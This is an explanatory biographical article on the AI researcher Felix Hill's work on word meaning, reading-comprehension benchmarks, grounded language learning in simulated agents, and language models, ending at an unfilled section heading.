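# Felix Hill: a career in language research, from Cambridge to Google DeepMind

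## From mathematics to language research: Cambridge, Montreal and Facebook, to 2016

Felix Hill was an artificial intelligence researcher who studied how computer programs can learn the meaning of language. He earned his doctorate at the University of Cambridge and worked at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, from 2016. As a student he built SimLex-999 and the Children's Book Test, which test how well such programs capture meaning, and a system that finds a word from its definition. At DeepMind he turned to programs that learn words by acting in simulated worlds.

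Hill studied pure mathematics before turning to language. The biography in the slides of his 2020 lecture *Deep Learning for Language Understanding* lists an undergraduate and a master's degree in the subject, both from Oxford. He was a doctoral student at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory from 1 October 2012 to 29 November 2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *List of PhD students by supervisor*, and his supervisor was the computational linguist Anna Korhonen. He began with the "abstract concrete distinction in language", the difference between words like *envy* and words like *dog*, but his finished thesis, *Representing linguistic meaning in distributed memories from words to sentences and beyond*, was broader.

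Two collaborations outside Cambridge drew Hill towards neural networks. In early summer 2014 he arrived in Montreal as a visiting student in the group of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. There he met Kyunghyun Cho, then a postdoctoral researcher, who became a regular co-author. Cho describes the meeting in *Bye, Felix* (2024). Hill also spent time at Facebook AI Research, where he did most of the work for *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015), his paper with Bordes and colleagues on reading children's books.

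A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the outputs are close to correct. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the words around or before them. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the memory.

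### SimLex-999: similar words and related words

Embeddings are learned from which words occur together, but words that often occur together can differ in meaning. *Coffee* and *cup* are an example, since one is a drink and the other a solid object for drinking from. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) called this link association, or relatedness, and kept the word "similarity" for pairs such as *cup* and *mug*. A thesaurus needs similarity, and so does a translation system, which should replace a phrase with one that means the same, not one that merely occurs nearby.

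The most popular test of the time, WordSim-353, did not separate similarity from relatedness. People gave each pair of words a similarity score, but the instructions described the top of the scale as "VERY closely related" and counted opposites as similar. The SimLex-999 page at the University of Cambridge compares the two tests on two pairs. *Coast* and *shore* score about the same on both, with 9.10 on WordSim-353 and 9.00 on the newer SimLex-999. *Clothes* and *closet* score 8.00 on WordSim-353 but 1.96 on SimLex-999.

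Models had also reached the level of human agreement on WordSim-353. One neural model's scores had a correlation of 0.713 with the dataset's ratings, while the average correlation between two human raters was only 0.611. By the field's usual measure the problem was nearly solved, but nobody could automatically generate a thesaurus as trustworthy as a hand-made one.

Hill and his co-authors drew 900 of their 999 word pairs from a bank of about 72,000 free associations, in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind. They made the other 99 by pairing words at random. The set has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, spread across concrete and abstract words. 500 native English speakers, recruited online, rated the pairs by moving a slider from 0 to 6. The team explained similarity to them with examples rather than a formal definition: *cup* and *mug*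 are synonyms, *alligator* and *crocodile* are nearly synonyms, and *car* and *tyre* are only related. Each person rated 119 pairs, and after the team removed 99 inconsistent or careless raters, every pair still had at least 36 ratings.

To check whether people were rating similarity, the team had 100 others re-rate WordSim-353 under the new instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07, and the new ratings differed most from the originals for pairs that were associated but not similar.

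To score a model, one computes the cosine for each pair, ranks all the pairs by it, and compares that ranking with the human one. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d the difference between a pair's two ranks. Four pairs from the paper are enough to show it at work. Imagine a model that has learned association perfectly and nothing else, so that its output is simply the association strength from the free-association data:

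| Pair | Human similarity (rank) | Association strength (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| student / pupil | 9.40 (1) | 6.80 (1) | 0 |
| attention / awareness | 8.73 (2) | 0.10 (4) | 4 |
| win / dominate | 5.68 (3) | 0.41 (3) | 0 |
| smart / dumb | 0.60 (4) | 2.10 (2) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The pair *smart* and *dumb* lowers the correlation, as do the near-synonyms *attention* and *awareness*, which few people link in free association.

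On the full set, agreement between two human raters averaged 0.67, while the models of 2014 scored between 0.098 and 0.414. All the neural models that the team tested scored lower on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the full set, which is good evidence that association caused their errors. The journal version, *SimLex-999*, appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2015, and Hill kept a list of later scores on the Cambridge page. A model trained on ordinary text reached 0.56, one trained on paraphrases 0.68, and a hybrid that also drew on two hand-built lexical databases 0.76. The last two scores are above 0.67, but that figure was not a firm upper limit, because models are compared with the average of many raters. A single person compared with the average of the others scores 0.78.

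The concrete and abstract pairs go back to Hill's original thesis topic. Most research on word meaning had used concrete nouns, although 72% of the noun and verb types in a large sample of British English are more abstract than the word *war*. In his studies of models that learned from both images and text, the images helped more with concrete words than with abstract ones, as one would expect, since abstractions such as denial are hard to photograph. Hill and his co-authors suspected that models trained on text alone might never reach human level on SimLex-999, because people learn much of what they know about concrete things through the senses.

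### From a definition to a word

Embeddings of phrases and sentences are harder to test than embeddings of words, partly because nobody can say what the correct embedding of a sentence would be. In *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary*, Hill, Cho and colleagues (2015) used dictionaries as a large source of correct answers. The phrase "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa" should mean the same as *giraffe*, so the existing embedding of *giraffe* can serve as the correct answer for the phrase.

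They began by running Word2Vec, a program that learns embeddings, over about 8 billion words of text. This gave every word a target list of 500 numbers. From five dictionaries and the opening paragraphs of Simple Wikipedia articles they collected about 900,000 definitions of 100,000 words. A recurrent network then read each definition word by word. In the plainest kind of recurrent network, the memory A after word number t is

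A_t = φ(U·A_{t−1} + W·v_t + b)

Here v_t is the embedding of the current word, U and W are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ maps each result into a fixed range. The team used the LSTM version, which adds the gates. After the last word, a final step turns the memory into 500 numbers, the network's prediction of the defined word's embedding. Training adjusted the weights to bring the prediction closer to the word's actual embedding. The user types a description into the finished system, which returns the words whose embeddings are nearest to its prediction.

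The team also trained a much cruder model, a bag of words, which transforms the embeddings of the words in the definition and adds them up. Because the sum doesn't depend on word order, the model can't distinguish *dog bites man* from *man bites dog*.

The system's strong commercial rival as a reverse dictionary was OneLook, which searches 1,061 dictionaries. Ten native speakers wrote new one-sentence descriptions of 200 common words, so that neither system could look up the answer. OneLook and the best recurrent network each put the right word in their top ten 38% of the time, but the network put it in its top hundred more often, 66% of the time against 58%. OneLook's median rank for the right word was better, 18.5 against 26, because it tended to do either very well or very badly. On definitions already in its database, OneLook put the right word in its top ten 89% of the time, while no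 network reached 50%.

The mistakes are revealing too. For "a habit that might annoy your spouse", OneLook returned *sister-in-law* and other family members, while the recurrent network returned *bossiness*, *jealousy* and *rudeness*, which are habits. For "a native of a cold country", the network returned *Eskimo* and *Scandinavian*. No definition of those words in its dictionary data mentioned cold, so it must have made the connection through other words.

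The same models could answer crossword clues once the team restricted the candidates to words of the right length. On 150 longer general-knowledge clues, the best recurrent network ranked the correct answer third on average and placed it in the top ten over 60% of the time, ahead of two specialised crossword solvers. Its lead shrank as the clues got shorter. A clue like *culpability* (answer: *guilt*) calls for a synonym, which suits a solver with a database of old crossword answers.

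The bag-of-words model surprised the team by doing about as well as the recurrent network. It still found the right concepts when people shuffled the words of a description. It also correctly answered *Schoenberg* to a clue about a composer and pioneer of atonality, a name missing from the recurrent network's top five answers.

A year later, Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016) compared a wider range of methods for turning a sentence into a list of numbers in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*. They found that the best method depended on the intended use. Slow, complex networks usually did best when another program would be trained on the lists, while simple additive models did best when the lists were compared directly by cosine. The dictionary-trained bag of words, which ignores word order, was the most consistent across both uses. Cho later joked that the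 paper's biggest legacy was its two gigantic tables of numbers, which set a fashion for several years. In 2018, *An efficient framework for learning sentence representations* reported better representations than earlier methods had produced, with about a tenth of the training time.

### The Children's Book Test

In a longer text, the clue to a word may be many sentences back. The usual score for a language model averages over all the words in a text, so it is dominated by frequent words such as *on* and *at*, which carry little of the meaning. At Facebook, Hill worked with Antoine Bordes, Sumit Chopra and Jason Weston on a test that would score different kinds of words separately.

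They took 108 children's books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and divided them into passages of 21 consecutive sentences. The model is given the first 20 as context and must choose which of ten candidates is the word missing from the last. In one example, a Mr Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that a Mr Cropper dislikes female teachers and will make trouble for her. Cropper then turns out to be charming. Esther is relieved, and thinks that Mr *blank* "had exaggerated matters a little". The answer is Baxter, but a reader couldn't tell that from the last sentence alone. The missing word is always a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition, and the wrong candidates are normally of the same kind, so grammar alone rarely identifies the answer.

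Fifteen native speakers answered a tenth of the test questions, some with the context and some without. The table gives the percentage correct in Hill and colleagues' results:

| | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, last sentence only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| People, with context | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
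| LSTM, with context | 41.8 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Memory network, single words | 43.1 | 56.2 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| Memory network, windows | 49.3 | 55.4 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Memory network, windows and extra training signal | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Memory network, whole sentences | 31.8 | 30.5 | 50.2 | 32.6 |

Reading the 20 sentences of context raised people's scores on names by almost 30 points. The LSTM retained almost nothing useful from the same sentences, and its score rose by only one point. It did better than people on prepositions, probably because several candidates often fit and people prefer a less frequent one.

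A memory network stores pieces of the context separately. It compares the question with each piece and gives more weight to the pieces that match when it answers. Hill and his co-authors tried three sizes of piece, which were a single word, a short window of words centred on each mention of a candidate answer, and a whole sentence. The window worked best for names, and they called this the Goldilocks principle because the middle size was just right. This may be because a single word includes too little of its surroundings to match against the question, while a full sentence mixes the relevant words with others. Single-word memories did better on verbs and prepositions.

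The table supports the principle, but not cleanly. The formats differed in more than length, because the windows were built around the ten candidates and the sentence memories were not. For common nouns, plain windows scored slightly below single words (55.4 against 56.2). The large gains came with the extra training signal, in which the network treated the best-matching window around the correct answer as the right piece of memory and learned to score it above windows around wrong answers. The combination of windows and this signal also worked on a different test, on CNN news articles, where a single network scored 66.8% against a previous best of 63.8%.

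Later language models closed the gap that the test had exposed. In 2019 OpenAI reported that GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on names in the test's validation questions, both higher than the scores of Hill's human readers.

### "Syntax isn't a thing"

Hill saw results like the bag of words as support for a bold view he had held since before most of them existed. In 2014 he stopped at Cho's desk in Montreal and introduced himself as a linguist and computer scientist. Cho was keen to show him a new translation network that had uncovered an interpretable structure in a sentence. Hill answered, "Kyunghyun, syntax isn't a thing." Cho put the line on his slides for years afterwards to provoke audiences, who were often sceptical of neural networks.

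Syntax is the set of rules by which words group into phrases and phrases into sentences. Hill presented the claim in slightly hedged form at a Cambridge seminar on 29 May 2015. The title of his talk, *Deep consequences* (2015), says that syntax "(as we know it)" isn't a thing. He argued in the talk's abstract that neural language models learn what words mean while learning how to group and combine them, which loosely resembles how people learn. He added that they beat established systems at tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. He concluded that researchers can study such models to find out what structure language really has, with firmer evidence than before. His main example was the dictionary system.

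In a 2020 lecture he explained more clearly what he was arguing against, a "pipeline" view of language in which letters become words, words go through syntax, and only then does meaning come out. In the alternative he preferred, context and knowledge of the world feed in as well. One of his reasons was that the way meanings combine depends on the meanings themselves. A typical pet is brown, white or black and a typical fish is silver or grey, but a typical pet fish is orange, and no rule for modifying one noun with another predicts that. His diagram of the alternative still includes syntax, but not as a separate stage that must finish before meaning begins.

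A linguist would start with sentences whose meaning depends on word order. *Dog bites man* and *man bites dog* have the same words and opposite meanings. Hill's slides contain a better example, "The cat who bit the dog barked." Someone relying on what usually barks, or on which noun is next to the verb, would think the dog barked. English speakers can work out that it was the cat, however odd that sounds, so something that linguists call syntax must be overriding their expectations.

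A linguist could object that the tests were easy for bag-of-words models, which ignore word order, because a shuffled dictionary definition still conveys most of its meaning. Hill and colleagues conceded much of this in 2016. On one family of tests, models that ignored word order averaged 76.6 and order-sensitive models averaged 76.3. The team suggested that sentences whose meaning truly depends on order may be rare, or that the available tests may not measure what order contributes. They thought the second explanation was supported by the good results of a method based on little more than word counts.

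The Children's Book Test provides evidence for a further reply. The LSTM was weak on names but excellent on verbs and prepositions, the words that depend most on the grammar of the sentence around them. Nobody had given it any rules, so it had presumably learned a good deal of syntax from the text. This supports Hill if he is claiming that engineers don't need to build grammar in, or that the brain doesn't need to process it as a separate stage, but it counts against him if he is claiming that language has no such structure. His evidence from these years is much weaker for that last claim than for the others. He returned to the subject in 2024 with transformers, the network design behind current language models.

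## Teaching simulated agents the meaning of words at DeepMind

Hill's Cambridge dictionary system learned about things such as giraffes entirely from other words. As a student he had also tried adding images to text. At DeepMind he worked with programs that learned words while moving around a simulated room and handling the objects in it. Between 2017 and 2020 he and his colleagues studied how much language a neural network can learn this way, and how well it follows new instructions.

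Grounding means connecting words to what a system perceives and does, not only to other words. Someone who has grounded the word *pencil* can find a pencil in a room and pick it up. An agent is a program that perceives an environment and acts in it. Hill's agents typically received a picture of the room as a grid of pixels, and a written instruction. One part of the network turned the picture into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words. An LSTM then combined these lists with its memory of earlier moments, and the agent used the result to compute a probability for each possible action, such as stepping forward or turning left.

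Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Nobody tells the agent which moves to make. It tries actions, almost at random to begin with, and training raises the probability of those that led to more reward than usual. The total to maximise is

R = r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 30 steps later keeps about 74% of its value.

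### Words from pixels and rewards

*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), by Karl Moritz Hermann, Hill and others at DeepMind, describes a basic task in which an agent stood in a room with two objects and received an instruction that fitted only one of them. The agent got a reward for walking to the right object and a penalty for the wrong one. The vocabulary had 59 words, for things like shapes and colours.

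The agent learned nothing from these rewards alone, even after millions of attempts, because an agent that bumps into objects at random loses as often as it gains. A single number at the end of a long walk also isn't enough to determine whether the route, the object's appearance or the word made the difference.

To address this, the team also trained the network to make predictions. It predicted the next image after its own action and which instruction words went with the current view. It also replayed stored moments to predict whether a reward was about to follow and re-estimate how much reward lay ahead. These tasks needed no human labels, and the network could learn from its prediction errors even when it received no reward. An agent trained on all four tasks learned fastest.

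The agent needed a curriculum for longer instructions too. To follow an instruction like *find the green object in the red room*, it might have to make hundreds of small movements before getting any reward. It couldn't learn this from scratch, so the team trained it on a series of lessons, each with a larger layout or more words than the one before. After learning colours and shapes in some pairings, the trained agent could also follow instructions that paired them differently.

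The language was tiny and artificial, and a program written by the designers determined when agents received rewards. *BabyAI* (2018), which introduced a two-dimensional grid world for similar research, noted two further limitations, that agents in the 3D world couldn't change anything in it and that realistic simulation requires a lot of computing power.

In a follow-up, *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) borrowed experiments from child psychology. Their agent learned 56 one-word instructions, slowly at first and then suddenly much faster, as toddlers do. They also taught it a made-up word for an object such as a black pencil, then made it choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent trained on eight colour words and eight shape words chose by colour. Children usually choose by shape, but the agent did so only after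 training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Reward alone was enough for this simpler task, though reward prediction sped up learning, so the need for extra predictions depends on the task.

### Learning what counts as done

Reward programs become hard to write by hand as the language grows. For *build an L-like shape from red blocks*, the program would have to accept an L in any position and orientation, wherever the other blocks were. To judge whether an agent had followed instructions in ordinary English, it would have to be able to interpret English. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, including Jan Leike and Edward Grefenstette, replaced the program with a second neural network. They called the method AGILE.

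The second network, the reward model, receives an instruction c and an image of the world's current state s. Its output D(c, s) is an estimate of the probability that s fulfils c. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step where D is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. To train the reward model, the team used a fixed collection of instructions paired with correctly finished states, which count as positive examples. The negative examples are states that the agent itself has recently reached. Training minimises

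L = −mean[log D(c, s)] over the finished examples − mean[log(1 − D(c, s))] over the agent's states

so a confident mistake of either kind is expensive. The two networks train at the same time. When the agent reaches a wrong state that the reward model accepts, that state joins the negative examples and the model learns to reject it. The agent then has to get closer to what the instruction asks for.

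As the agent improves, more of its states are correct, but they all still count as negative examples, so the reward model learns to reject correct answers. To deal with these false negatives, the team ranked the agent's states by the reward model's score, discarded the top 75% as possibly correct, and used only the bottom 25% as negative examples. When the team used more of the states as negative examples, the agent learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

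The agent worked in a small grid world, which it saw in full from above. The first test had 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent that had the true reward and the reward-prediction task. AGILE learned more easily than an agent with the true reward alone, possibly because the reward model gave rewards too readily early on, making the agent's targets easier. The best results required more than 100,000 example states; with 8,000, the agent succeeded 60% of the time.

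The second test asked the agent to build shapes from blocks. Nobody wrote a reward program for it, and people judged 200 of the results. The agent built the right shape 58% of the time. Its success rate was 92% with four blocks on the board but only 24% with eight, because the spare blocks got in its way.

The team also changed the physics by making red squares immovable, and the agent's success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the old reward model raised it to 69.3%. What the reward model had learned about the meaning of instructions therefore carried over to the changed world, but the agent recovered less than half of what it had lost.

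Despite Hill's slogan that syntax isn't a thing, in most of the experiments the team reassembled the network for each instruction, with one module per word, connected according to the instruction's grammatical structure. An LSTM that read the instruction as a plain string of words still reached 97.5% on the first test, so the built-in grammar added only about two points on those instructions.

### New combinations of familiar words

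Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands *John loves Mary* also understands *Mary loves John*. Critics have long said that neural networks lack this property, and in 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that some networks failed to recombine familiar commands. Many researchers concluded that networks need special parts for handling symbols. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues looked instead at the environments in which networks learn.

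Their agent had no special parts. It saw a 3D room from a first-person viewpoint and could grip, lift and move objects. It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When the team told it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a harder version, the agent learned to lift every object and to put some on a bed or a tray. It put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time.

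To find out what the environment contributed, the team cut the set to ten objects. The agent practised putting three of them on the bed, and only lifted the other seven. The team ran the same task in a flat grid of 9 by 9 squares seen from above, and again in a grid where the agent saw only the 5 by 5 squares around itself, so that the picture scrolled as it moved. The table gives the percentage of correct trials in Hill and colleagues' results:

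| Environment | Trained combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, whole board in view | 99 | 40 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99 | 63 |

Changing the viewpoint closed most of the gap between the grid and the room. Control experiments ruled out the possibility that hiding part of the board was enough to explain this. The more likely reason is that the agent always appeared in the same place in its view, so a situation looked the same wherever on the board it arose. The figures are averages over only five agents, and the agents varied a good deal in both grids.

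Movement also helped. When tested on new pairs of colour and shape, an agent that could walk up to the objects chose correctly every time, while a nearly identical network that judged from a single still picture was right 80% of the time. The moving agent sees each object from many angles, which amounts to extra training data.

The number of words in training mattered most clearly for negation. The agent learned to follow instructions like *find something that is not a box* with some objects, then had to follow them with others. After training on six objects, it was right 40% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It had probably learned that *not a box* meant any of the other training objects. It reached 60% after training on 40 objects and 78% after training on 100.

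These results refute the charge in its strongest form, because an ordinary network can apply a verb to an object it has never used with that verb. Its success also depends so much on the environment that a failure with bare symbols proves little about networks in general. But a 63% success rate falls well short of the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn described. A person who can put a cup on a bed doesn't fail more than a third of the time with a toy. The simulation also made the verbs easy to transfer, because lifting took the same movements whatever the object's shape. Hill and colleagues acknowledged this and said they couldn't explain why the network generalised.

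Another limitation is that none of these tasks depended on word order, which distinguishes *John loves Mary* from *Mary loves John*. The AGILE instructions did, since a red circle above a blue square isn't a blue square above a red circle. The AGILE agent did as well on the 10% of instructions held back from training as on the rest, but this was the version with the grammar built in.

### A new word after one hearing

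All these agents needed a lot of practice with each word. A young child can attach a new word to an unfamiliar object after hearing it once, an ability psychologists call fast mapping. Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, built an agent that could also do this.

Each episode began with three objects in a room. When the agent looked directly at one, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". Once it had all three names, the simulation shuffled the objects and gave an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The names changed at random between episodes, so *dax* might mean a cup in one and a football in the next. The network's weights therefore couldn't encode a fixed meaning of *dax*, but over as many as a billion steps of training the agent could learn to store new names and use them. Its weights didn't change during the tests afterwards. Language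 models have a similar ability, called in-context learning, to pick up a task from examples in their input.

The team designed a memory with two columns, inspired by the psychologist Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory of human memory. At each moment, the agent writes an embedding of the words it receives in one column and an embedding of what it sees in the other. To recall something, it forms a query and compares it with the entries in the word column using cosine similarity. It then retrieves the visual embeddings stored beside the closest matches and combines them, giving the best matches the most weight. When an instruction mentions a dax, the agent can therefore recall views of the dax.

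The team compared this design with three others, and trained each with and without an extra task, reconstruction, in which the network had to rebuild the current image and words from its own internal summary. Hill and colleagues reported these percentages of correct choices, where guessing gives 33%:

| Memory | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM only | 33 | 61 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 34 | 64 |
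| Transformer | 32 | 98 |
| Two-column memory | 33 | 98 |
| Transformer, limited to 100 steps | not reported | 73 |
| Two-column memory, limited to 100 steps | not reported | 98 |

No design did better than guessing without the reconstruction task, so that task deserves at least as much credit as the memory. The Differentiable Neural Computer also has an external store, but it merges image and words into a single entry, so the agent can't easily use one to look up the other. A transformer, which here compares stored moments with one another, can learn to separate the two itself. It fell behind only when its memory was about as short as an episode. Twenty slots were enough for the two-column memory if it stored something only when the incoming words changed.

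An agent that had trained with 20 different objects did almost as well with objects it had never seen. But after training with three objects in the room, it was right only about 70% of the time with five and 50% with eight. It scored 55% when it had to apply the new name to a different object of the same kind, and 88% after training to do this.

The instruction *Put the dax on the bed* combines a word the agent has heard once, *dax*, with words it learned over a long time. The agent followed such instructions almost perfectly if its training had included putting newly named objects somewhere. If it had only lifted newly named objects in training, it made more mistakes but still did much better than chance.

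The training included a small reward for visiting each object, because without it the agent rarely collected the names it needed. The team could replace that reward with one for encountering new words and sights when the agent used the two-column memory, but not when it used the Differentiable Neural Computer.

Every new word named a visible object, and the agent kept it only until the end of the episode. Hill and colleagues left the move to a permanent vocabulary for future work. In a second simulated world, the agent averaged only 65% on new objects, where guessing would give 50%, and the results varied widely between runs.

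### SIMA and the move to pretrained models

Hill was later one of more than 90 authors of the report on SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which follows instructions in commercial video games and research simulations. The report, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), cited his 2019 results as a reason to expect that rich worlds help an agent learn language. The team trained SIMA by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. People played the games, and the agent learned to reproduce their keyboard and mouse actions from the on-screen image and a written instruction.

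On short tasks in the space game *No Man's Sky*, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time. Experienced human players succeeded 60% of the time under the same strict judging, and a version of the agent that received no instructions succeeded 11% of the time. Across seven environments, SIMA did 67% better on average than agents trained on one environment each. It also did better than a version without vision networks pretrained on large collections of images and video. However, SIMA still learned language from scratch, from the annotated gameplay.

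That changed with SIMA 2 in late 2025, which starts from Gemini, Google's pretrained model of language and images. The SIMA Team (2025) reported in *SIMA 2* that the agent's success rate was about twice that of the first SIMA. Much of the agent's understanding of words clearly comes from Gemini. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it goes to the red one, and it follows instructions in French and Mandarin although all its gameplay training was in English. In Minecraft, which it hadn't trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA.

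Pretraining didn't teach the model to act, though. Without the gameplay training, two versions of Gemini succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks, even after the team worked hard on the prompts. The gameplay training also lowered performance on mathematics and science tests, where SIMA 2 scores 15% to 20% lower than the original Gemini.

The SIMA Team used a new form of the AGILE idea to let SIMA 2 practise in an unfamiliar game. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another watched the video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. Like AGILE's reward model, the second Gemini model judged whether the agent had followed the instruction, but it had already learned language beforehand. The agent improved steadily by training on its own scored attempts.

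Google DeepMind has continued in this direction. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a new version of the system that generates interactive worlds. An earlier version had supplied test environments for SIMA 2. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the company's latest vision-language-action model for robots. Such models, which include SIMA 2, start from a pretrained model and learn to produce actions. Hill's early agents learned words and actions together from scratch, whereas the newer ones know most of their language before they learn to act. It is uncertain how well skills from games will transfer to robots. Julian Togelius of New York University, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, was open to the possibility but observed that "the real world is both harder and easier than video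 games."

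## Language models, and whether meaning needs a link to the world

While Hill's agents were learning a few dozen words in simulated rooms, other researchers were training language models on huge amounts of text. These models had much larger vocabularies, although they had never perceived or handled anything. Hill also helped build benchmarks for language models, connected one to images, and studied how they learn a task from a few examples. During those years, his view of what meaning requires changed.

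### How a transformer uses context

In *the beetle drove off*, the verb suggests that the beetle is a car. Hill used this sentence to explain the transformer in his 2020 lecture, part of a series by DeepMind and University College London. A transformer starts with an embedding e for each word and uses three tables of learned weights to make three new lists from it:

q = e·W_q, k = e·W_k, v = e·W_v

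Here q is a query, k a key and v a value. To update *beetle*, the network compares its query with the key of every word in view, which gives each word j a similarity score s_j. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then mixes the values in those proportions:

λ_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

new list for *beetle* = Σ λ_j·v_j

If *drove* gets a large weight, it strongly influences the new list for *beetle*. Researchers call this operation attention. A transformer runs several copies of it in parallel, called heads, and repeats the process in further layers. A recurrent network has to fit everything it has processed into a memory of fixed size, whereas attention can use any word in the context directly.

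Hill matched the parts of this design to features of language. Many words have related senses, as *face* does in a person's face and a clock face, and embeddings can reflect the overlap. The right sense depends on context, sometimes on distant words, which the model can use through attention. He also thought skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer to the next one, could let the interpretation of a whole sentence influence the interpretation of single words.

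Hill's main example of a trained transformer was BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. BERT is trained to predict 15% of the words in a text, most of which are hidden from it. It also learns to judge whether one sentence really followed another. A small amount of further training then adapts it to a new task. Hill saw this as a way to supply the background knowledge that understanding requires, but added that such knowledge comes "not always from language". He ended the lecture by discussing his agents.

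Hill belonged to a group around Samuel Bowman of New York University that built two benchmarks for comparing language models. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine existing tests, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the scores. By early July 2019, a little over a year later, the best model scored 88.4 against a human baseline of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, replaced it with eight harder tasks, including choosing the likelier cause of an event. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a model passed the human baseline on 29 December 2020, about 20 months after SuperGLUE's release, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. As *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out, this was an average, and people were still ahead on some tasks. For example, people scored 100 on working out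 what a pronoun refers to, while the model scored 95.9.

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large enough language model could often do a new task without further training, by learning from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had designed GPT-3's training to produce this ability, which is called in-context learning.

### Showing images to a frozen language model

Hill's agents could learn a new name like *dax* from one hearing, but only after very long training on exactly that task. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues including Hill tried to get the same ability from a language model that had never been trained for it. Their system, Frozen, used a transformer with 7 billion weights, already trained on web text, and kept those weights fixed.

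A second network, the image encoder, turns a picture into two lists of numbers, each the size of a word embedding. The language model receives them ahead of the caption, as if they were two words. Training on about three million captioned pictures maximises

log p(caption | image) = Σ log p(y_l | i_1, i_2, y_1, …, y_{l−1})

where i_1 and i_2 are the two image lists and y_l is word number l of the caption. When the language model gives the right word too low a probability, the error signal passes back through it and changes only the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to present images in a form that the language model can already use. Afterwards a user can mix pictures and text freely in the input, for instance by giving four pictures with questions and answers, then a fifth picture with only a question.

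The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a standard benchmark of questions about images:

| System | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Encoder trained on blacked-out images | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Language model's weights trained too | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Whole system trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Giving Frozen examples improved its accuracy, and so did keeping the language model's weights fixed. According to the team, further training damages what the language model has learned because there is far less captioned data than text. But with four examples, the images added only about five percentage points, because a good language model can often guess a likely answer from the question. A version of Frozen that was also trained on the benchmark's own questions scored 48.4% with no examples, and a specialised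 system scored 73.8%.

The captions in the training data had general words like *person* in place of proper names, so any knowledge of particular people had to come from text. When shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers. The team hand-picked this sample, though. On a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, Frozen scored only 12.6% when given four examples. A version with a much smaller language model scored 6.6%.

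In the test closest to Hill's earlier work, the team labelled pictures of two kinds of thing with nonsense words, *dax* and *blicket*, and had Frozen name a new picture. It was right 53.4% of the time after one picture of each kind and 58.9% after five, compared with 50% for random guessing. With five new names, it did hardly better than guessing. A system trained for such tasks reached 84.2% with two names and five pictures of each. The team described Frozen as a proof of concept, and the results support no more than that. An ability learned from text carried over to images, but only weakly, and only after the encoder had been trained on millions of captions to put images into a form the language model could use.

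### Where in-context learning comes from

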